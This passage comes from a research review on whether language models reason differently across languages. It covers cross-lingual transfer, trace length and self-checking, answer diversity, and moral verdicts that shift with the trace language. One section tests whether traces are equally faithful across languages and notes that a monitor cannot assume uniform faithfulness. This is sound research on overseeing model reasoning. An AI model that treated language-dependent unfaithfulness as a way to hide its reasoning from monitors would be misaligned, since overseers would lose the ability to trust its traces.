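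| Trained on puzzles in | English test | Chinese test | German test | French test | Swahili test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9 | 20.5 | 22.9 | 21.8 | 17.3 |
| Chinese | 22.4 | 27.5 | 23.1 | 22.1 | 18.3 |
| German | 23.8 | 21.1 | 26.4 | 23.5 | 19.4 |
| French | 23.0 | 20.8 | 24.2 | 25.6 | 19.0 |
| Swahili | 20.4 | 18.3 | 19.7 | 19.3 | 32.2 |

Write G(a, b) for the gain on questions in language b after training on questions in language a. The share of the gain that carries over is

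T(a, b) = G(a, b) / G(b, b).

The ratio is 21.1 / 27.5 = 0.77 for German training and Chinese tests, and 17.3 / 32.2 = 0.54 for English training and Swahili tests. German puzzles helped more than English ones on tests in Chinese, French and Swahili, so English is not an especially good language to train on.

The rest of the gain seems to depend on familiarity with particular puzzles in a particular language. On 30 kinds of puzzle that were absent from training, German training raised Chinese accuracy by 8.7 points and Chinese training raised it by 8.9, so T was 0.98. For English training and Swahili tests, T rose to 0.80. This is strong evidence that the skills the models learned for solving unfamiliar puzzles were largely independent of the language of the training questions. But because the traces were mostly in English, it is unclear whether those skills would carry over to a different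 reasoning language.

### Reasoning transfers better than knowledge

Part of the disagreement about transfer comes from tests that mix reasoning with factual recall. Before most open models wrote long reasoning traces, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners*. They fine-tuned four models of about 7 billion parameters in English and tested them in nine other languages. One set of questions needed no outside facts and included sums, instructions for rearranging a list of words, and logic problems about invented names.

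Their measure of transfer starts from C_s, the set of questions that a model answers correctly in the training language s, and asks what share of these it also answers correctly in another language t. With A for the accuracy of random guessing, the transfer ratio is

(|C_s ∩ C_t| / |C_s| − A) / (1 − A).

Suppose a model answers 80 four-option questions correctly in English and 74 of them correctly in German. The overlap is 74 / 80 = 0.925 and guessing would give 0.25, so the ratio is (0.925 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.90.

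On the questions that needed no facts, the ratio was often above 90% in seven of the nine languages. Hu and colleagues then used questions that do need facts, such as whether some everyday claim is true, and varied how many of the relevant facts they supplied. The ratio fell as they supplied fewer facts. Training Llama-2 in German, Chinese, Arabic or Hebrew made little difference, but the model's knowledge of the test language mattered. Transfer from English to Hebrew was poor, but it passed 95% in a version of the model with extra training in Hebrew. This agrees with the much later results for Swahili.

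Hu and colleagues propose that models use the same neurons to reason in different languages but store knowledge separately for each language. They found that hidden states were more alike across languages on reasoning questions than on factual ones. But their models had to choose an answer immediately, without a reasoning trace. The study therefore tested short internal calculations, where the case for sharing is already strong. It can't show whether a model plans a long solution the same way in two languages.

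More recent work supports the finding about knowledge. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed Persian text about certain people and things from a model's further training, so that the model could learn the facts about them only in English. The model then scored 39.9% on a measure of how much of this knowledge was available in Persian, which means that some facts carried over but most did not.

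Reasoning can also depend on recall, because real problems often require facts that the question doesn't supply. A model could apply the same logic in French and Swahili but reach different answers because it recalls different facts in each language. On a strict reading, the surface view concerns only the logic. But if a model recalls a fact in one language and misses it in another, its traces differ in more than wording. The dependence view could be right in this respect even if the reasoning is shared across languages.

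The training domain also limits transfer. Yong and colleagues found that models trained to reason about science and mathematics didn't consistently benefit from longer reasoning in other subjects, and sometimes did worse on questions about local customs. This happened even in English, so language can't be the only obstacle.

Moral reasoning seems to depend more on the training language than mathematics does. *MET* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on moral reasoning in one language at a time and tested it in six. Training in English, Spanish or Malay improved scores in the other two, but Chinese didn't fit this pattern. Korean training raised the Korean score by 9.8 points, an unusually large gain. Training in English or Chinese lowered the score in that same language, while training in a different language raised it. The paper suggests that training in a single language can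 reinforce that language's cultural biases. The study covers only one small model and six languages, so other explanations are possible, but a language-independent skill should not produce such uneven results.

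## Does the content of the reasoning change with its language?

A model that is equally accurate in Korean and English could still reason differently in each, for example by checking its work less or trying other methods. Such differences would be the best behavioural evidence for the dependence view. In mathematics, researchers have found that traces in different languages differ in length and in how much checking they contain, although imprecise measurement may explain part of this. The clearest effects are on open-ended and moral questions, where changing only the language of the trace changes which answers a model favours.

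Many studies change the language of the question and the trace together, which mixes the effects of the two, as it does with accuracy. The most useful studies keep the question the same and change only the language of the trace.

### Shorter traces

*EfficientXLang* (Ahuja, Vaddamanu and Patra, 2025) kept the questions and final answers in English and told three models, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-235B, to reason in one of seven other languages. Each model attempted every problem 16 times. DeepSeek-R1's results are the most useful because at least 90% of its traces were in the requested language. QwQ-32B wrote only 6% of its traces in Spanish when told to, so its apparent 88% reduction in tokens is weak evidence about reasoning in Spanish.

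The table shows DeepSeek-R1's results on the easiest and hardest of the four tests. Accuracy counts only traces in the requested language.

| Trace language | Tokens saved, MATH-500 | Accuracy, MATH-500 | Tokens saved, AIME 2025 | Accuracy, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 75% | – | 66% |
| Russian | 37% | 74% | 13% | 60% |
| Chinese | 18% | 75% | 20% | 55% |
| Spanish | 33% | 74% | 37% | 55% |
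| Arabic | 27% | 74% | 37% | 53% |
| Hindi | 18% | 74% | 26% | 50% |
| Turkish | 6% | 74% | 32% | 50% |
| Korean | 38% | 74% | 48% | 46% |

Ahuja and colleagues conclude that reasoning in languages other than English saves tokens without reducing accuracy. Their main measure counts a problem as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeds, which hides much of the accuracy loss on AIME. Korean had the shortest traces on AIME 2025 and also the lowest accuracy, so some of those traces may have stopped too soon. But on AIME 2024, Hindi and Turkish traces were 14% and 11% longer than English ones.

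MATH-500 is a better example of equal accuracy with different amounts of writing. But a much smaller model scored 95% on this test in the study by Barua and colleagues, so DeepSeek-R1 probably lost a quarter of the points mostly because of how its answers were graded. If so, it was close to the maximum score in all eight languages, and writing more in English could have improved its accuracy only slightly.

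The non-English traces may be shorter only because those languages are more compact. Ahuja and colleagues had GPT-4o translate them into English and report that they remained shorter than the original English ones, which they take as a sign of "genuine shifts in reasoning behavior". However, the table they cite gives token counts by reasoning language and doesn't label any as counts after translation, so it is unclear how much shorter the translated traces were. Lasbordes and colleagues also found that translators can shorten long texts. Translating English traces into Korean and back would show how much of the difference comes from translation.

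Token counts give a simpler reason to think content was missing. Languages such as Hindi probably need more tokens than English for the same content, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos found for Greek. A Hindi trace with 18% fewer tokens would then have more than 18% less content.

In one example, Qwen3 used the same method to simplify √242 in English and Chinese, but checked its work more in English. Asked in English, the model factored 242 as 2 × 11² and got 11√2. It then squared the result to check it, went over the factors again, and tried dividing by 11 first to see whether that changed anything. In Chinese, it factored the number once, applied the same rule and stopped.

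Ahuja and colleagues also asked GPT-4o whether the English or the translated trace was better. On MATH-500, it preferred the translated traces in 86–97% of cases for six languages, but in only 56% for Chinese. These figures are weak evidence of the quality of the reasoning, because the instructions favoured concise answers and GPT-4o was judging its own translations. The comparison also used only problems the model had solved in both languages, which excludes cases where a missing check led to a wrong answer.

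Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models*, list other reasons why a response might be shorter, including a premature answer, a trace in the wrong language and a run that hit its limit. They have published a plan for testing these explanations but no results yet. The plan is to vary the languages of the question and trace separately, across 240 problems, eight languages, three models and three token limits.

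### Checking, subgoals and mistranslation

Saji and colleagues counted four behaviours in QwQ-32B's traces on grade-school problems: setting subgoals, checking results, abandoning a failed approach, and working backwards from the goal. They compared traces in English and in the question's language for the same questions. All four behaviours were more common when the model reasoned in English, and it was also more accurate. Setting subgoals and checking results were the most common behaviours in the other languages.

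This agrees with the √242 example, although Saji and colleagues treat the extra checking as a sign of richer reasoning, while Ahuja and colleagues treat it as overthinking. Either could be right, depending on whether the problem is hard enough for a check to catch a mistake.

However, the counts are per trace and aren't adjusted for length. If an English trace has six checks in 1,200 words and a Hindi one has four in 800, the model checks at the same rate in both. GPT-4o-mini did the counting, and it may miss more in languages it reads less well. Its counts matched native speakers' counts for 73–83% of Hindi traces and 67–87% of Malayalam ones, depending on the behaviour, in samples of only 30 traces each.

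Reasoning in English can also cause errors when the question is in another language. Saji and colleagues give the example of a Hindi problem in which Mike writes to three pen pals. When the model reasoned in English, it calculated as if Mike sent two letters a week in total, rather than two to each pen pal, and answered two hours instead of three. It got the problem right when it reasoned in Hindi.

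GPT-4o-mini attributed between 30% and 77% of the wrong answers from English reasoning on grade-school problems to mistranslation, with the highest shares in languages with little training data. On graduate-level science questions, the range was 33–44%. English reasoning still produced fewer errors overall. The method may overcount mistranslations, because GPT-4o-mini was given only the English trace and was told that its answer was wrong. It could not check whether a trace in the original language avoided the mistake. Its verdicts matched native speakers' in 77% of 150 cases.

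Such errors arise because the model has to restate the question when its trace is in a different language from the question. They are weak evidence for the dependence view, since a model could misread "two letters each" as "two letters" and then reason about the wrong problem exactly as it would in Hindi.

### Can a line of thought move between languages?

If the language changes only the wording, reasoning begun in one language should be just as useful in another. In the trace-swapping experiment described earlier, Zhao, Liu and colleagues also gave a model the same Swahili traces with English questions. Its accuracy was 33%, compared with 26% when the questions were in Swahili, so the question's language had some effect even when the trace was identical.

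They also measured whether a swap changes which problems the model solves. If C is the set solved with the original traces and C′ the set solved with traces from another language, their measure is

|C ∩ C′| / |C ∪ C′|.

The overlap (intersection over union) between the sets of problems solved correctly in two languages was higher for related languages and for those with plenty of training data. The researchers interpret this as greater agreement in meaning between the traces, but the overlap also rises with accuracy. If the two sets are statistically independent and each contains a share a of the problems, the expected overlap is about a² / (2a − a²) = a / (2 − a), which is 0.82 when accuracy is 90% and 0.25 when it is 40%.

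A finished trace usually states the answer, so a successful swap may show only that the model can copy a number. The first few words of a trace rarely contain the answer, which makes them a better test. In *Multilingual Test-Time Scaling via Initial Thought Transfer*, Bajpai and Chakraborty (2025) studied these openings in two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They used the 30 AIME 2025 problems in English, Italian, German, Portuguese, Vietnamese and Tagalog, and sampled 100 openings of 32 tokens for each problem and language.

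After translation into English, the Vietnamese and Tagalog openings resembled the English ones less than the European openings did, and they varied more among themselves. One possible reason is that 32 tokens cover fewer words in Tagalog than in English. Each question was in the same language as its trace, so some of the difference may also come from reading the question.

Bajpai and Chakraborty transferred the openings by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on the English ones, not by inserting them into traces in other languages. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 11% to 35% in Tagalog, from 14% to 34% in Portuguese and from 9% to 16% in Vietnamese.

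Accuracy in English also rose, from 18% to 34%, which weakens the evidence that a line of thought can carry over from one language to another. The training seems to have helped the model generally. It may also have made the model more likely to reason in English, and the openings apparently came from the same 30 problems used in the test. The results were unstable too. A version trained on openings in four languages scored 0% in German at the two highest token limits.

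A more direct test would be to translate an English opening into Tagalog and have the model continue the trace in Tagalog from there. If accuracy were higher than with the model's own Tagalog openings, that would mean the model starts differently in Tagalog and loses accuracy as a result.

### Do models rely on their traces equally in every language?

A trace is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. In the test described earlier, Zhao, Liu and colleagues altered a number in the last sentence. They conclude that models rely on their traces more in other languages than in English.

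Another of their tests doesn't support this. When they removed the last third of each trace, the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell by 26 points in English, 30 in German, 21 in French and 14 in Chinese. By this measure, the model relied on English traces about as much as on the others. The first test may mostly measure how readily a model copies a number, and copying a wrong number is a poor sign of faithfulness.

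Qwen3-14B gave the altered number as its answer in only 3–10% of cases across languages, with English in the middle of the range. Zhao, Liu and colleagues suggest that the Qwen3 models may have memorised these problems. But removing the last third of the trace lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 75 points in English and 64 in French, which is hard to explain if the model had memorised the answers.

So a monitor can't assume that a trace is equally faithful in every language, but English traces aren't consistently less faithful. These tests used only grade-school mathematics. They measure whether a model uses what it writes, so they can't reveal influences on the answer that the trace leaves out.

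### Do separate hidden states mean separate reasoning?

In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) kept questions and answers in English and varied only the language of the reasoning trace. They tested 15 languages on Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and on a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

They first compared hidden states in Qwen3-8B. For each language l and layer j, they averaged the states over all the tokens in a trace and then over all the questions. Writing this average as h̄_j(l), they defined a language's distance from English as

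d_j(l) = 1 − cos(h̄_j(l), h̄_j(English)).

The languages remained separate throughout the model, including in the middle layers. Chinese, French, Spanish and German were close to English, while Hebrew, Bulgarian and Tagalog were farther away. Xu and Zhang describe these as distinct regions of the model's "thinking space".

The separation doesn't show that the model reasons differently in each region. As in the patching experiment on SmolLM3-3B, each average is roughly c̄ + u_l, so the averages would differ even if c̄ were identical in all 15 languages. The language part u_l might represent only the language the model is writing in. One could instead subtract each language's average from its hidden states and compare what remains for the same question across languages. If the remainders matched closely, the separate regions would reflect little besides the language.

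Their results on the answers themselves are more informative. They asked 100 open-ended questions, took 15 answers to each, and used a classifier to group answers that were effectively the same. The diversity score is the number of groups divided by 15:

| Model | English traces | Average of the other languages | Most diverse single language | One trace in each of 15 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
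| Qwen3-8B | 28.6% | 36.0% | 41.3% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 26.2% | 31.5% | 36.9% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.0% | 40.3% | 43.4% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 38.3% | 46.0% | 52.4% | 52.1% |

Qwen3-8B gave about four different answers out of 15 with English traces and between six and seven with mixed languages. Ratings of answer quality fell by only 1 to 2 points on a 100-point scale when the traces weren't in English.

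Answers were more diverse in languages farther from English, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.88. This could still be due to fluency, since the distant languages mostly have less training text and a model may be less predictable when it writes in them.

Mixing languages helps test this explanation. If the model ranks the possible answers in the same order in every language, and some languages only spread its choices more evenly, then one answer from each language should, on average, be no more varied than 15 answers from the language with the most even spread. But the mixture beat the best single language in three of the four models above, and in two of the four on a second set of questions. Though the margins were only 1 to 4 points, these results suggest that at least some models favour different answers in different languages, as the dependence view predicts.

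### Cultural and factual questions

Xu and Zhang also tested multiple-choice questions about everyday life in different countries and about personal values. They measured how evenly a model's answers were spread over countries or values, on a scale from 0 to 100. On the values questions, Qwen3-8B scored 40 with English traces, 52 when they translated the question into 15 languages, and 59 when they kept the question in English and varied the language of the trace. Varying the trace language gave a wider spread than translating the question for all four models and both kinds of question. But a model that answered at random would score highest, so a wide spread doesn't mean the Hebrew traces expressed views common among Hebrew speakers.

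*x1* examined whether the cultural facts in a trace were correct. After models were trained to reason in the language associated with a culture, they recalled slightly fewer relevant facts per trace (0.56 to 0.70 fewer on average), but the accuracy of those facts rose by 5.7–7.9%. The training may have had other effects, so the language of the trace may not be the only cause.

For factual questions, *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) varies the language of the question and the language the model is told to think in. Its prompts deliberately omit the usual request to reason step by step, so the experiment measures the effect of the instruction more than the effect of written reasoning.

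### Moral judgements

Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) separate the two effects most completely in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*. They tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, on 847 dilemmas from an English-language Reddit forum and 1,048 from a Chinese collection. Each model had to decide whether the narrator had acted wrongly. They tested every combination of English and Chinese for the dilemma and the reasoning trace.

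In one Chinese dilemma, the administrator of a discussion site deletes all the threads about a controversial public figure. A model working in English called this wrong because it was censorship. In Chinese, it excused the deletion because the administrator was trying to keep order. Both the story and the reasoning trace changed language, so the example can't show which change mattered. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) has the same limitation. It found that the moral values in models' explanations vary with language, but didn't separate the question's language from the explanation's.

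Li and colleagues use the four combinations to separate them. The first and third rows below show how much the share of "wrong" verdicts changed in a typical model. The other two rows show how many individual verdicts changed, averaged over the nine models.

| Measure | Only the story's language changes | Only the trace's language changes |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in share of "wrong" verdicts, Reddit | 3.5 points | 7.2 points |
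| Individual verdicts changed, Reddit | 18% | 18% |
| Shift in share of "wrong" verdicts, Chinese collection | 3.3 points | 6.9 points |
| Individual verdicts changed, Chinese collection | 16% | 13% |

The trace's language shifted the verdicts overall about twice as much as the story's language did, a result Li and colleagues emphasise, but it did not change more individual verdicts. Changes due to the story's language tended to cancel out, whereas Chinese traces generally made the models more lenient. In eight of the models, changing the trace's language altered 19.3% of the Reddit verdicts, and 68% of those changes went from "wrong" to "not wrong". The net shift is therefore 19.3 × (0.68 − 0.32), or about 7 percentage points.

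Several things besides language could have made the models more lenient. The prompt told them to be "a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", which may have led them to play a role. In a small test of 30 stories and three models, telling them to keep their English moral standards removed only 12–33% of the changes in verdict. Chinese traces also had about a quarter as many characters. Each Chinese character carries more information, but the models may also have deliberated less, and shorter explanations tended to come with more lenient verdicts. Some models ignored the instruction to reason in English when the story was in Chinese. Among the six that mostly followed it, the language of the trace shifted verdicts by 5.2 points and the language of the story shifted them by 3.5.

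The models' priorities changed less between languages than their verdicts did. Li and colleagues estimated how strongly considerations such as harm, loyalty and fairness predicted each model's verdicts. The ranking of these considerations was similar across languages, with an average correlation of 0.88. The researchers conclude that the models apply the same priorities more leniently in Chinese.

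Verdicts changed less often when the English and Chinese texts were similar. Among pairs with the most similar reasoning, 14% of verdicts changed, compared with 19% overall. The figure fell to 3% when the explanations given with the verdicts were also very similar, but opposite verdicts tend to come with different explanations. The 14% figure is therefore the better guide, and it suggests that many verdicts changed even though the reasoning looked much the same.

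It would also help to know how many verdicts change between two English prompts worded slightly differently. If rewording the prompt also changed 18% of them, most of the individual changes would reflect how finely balanced the dilemmas are, but the consistent shift towards leniency would still need an explanation.
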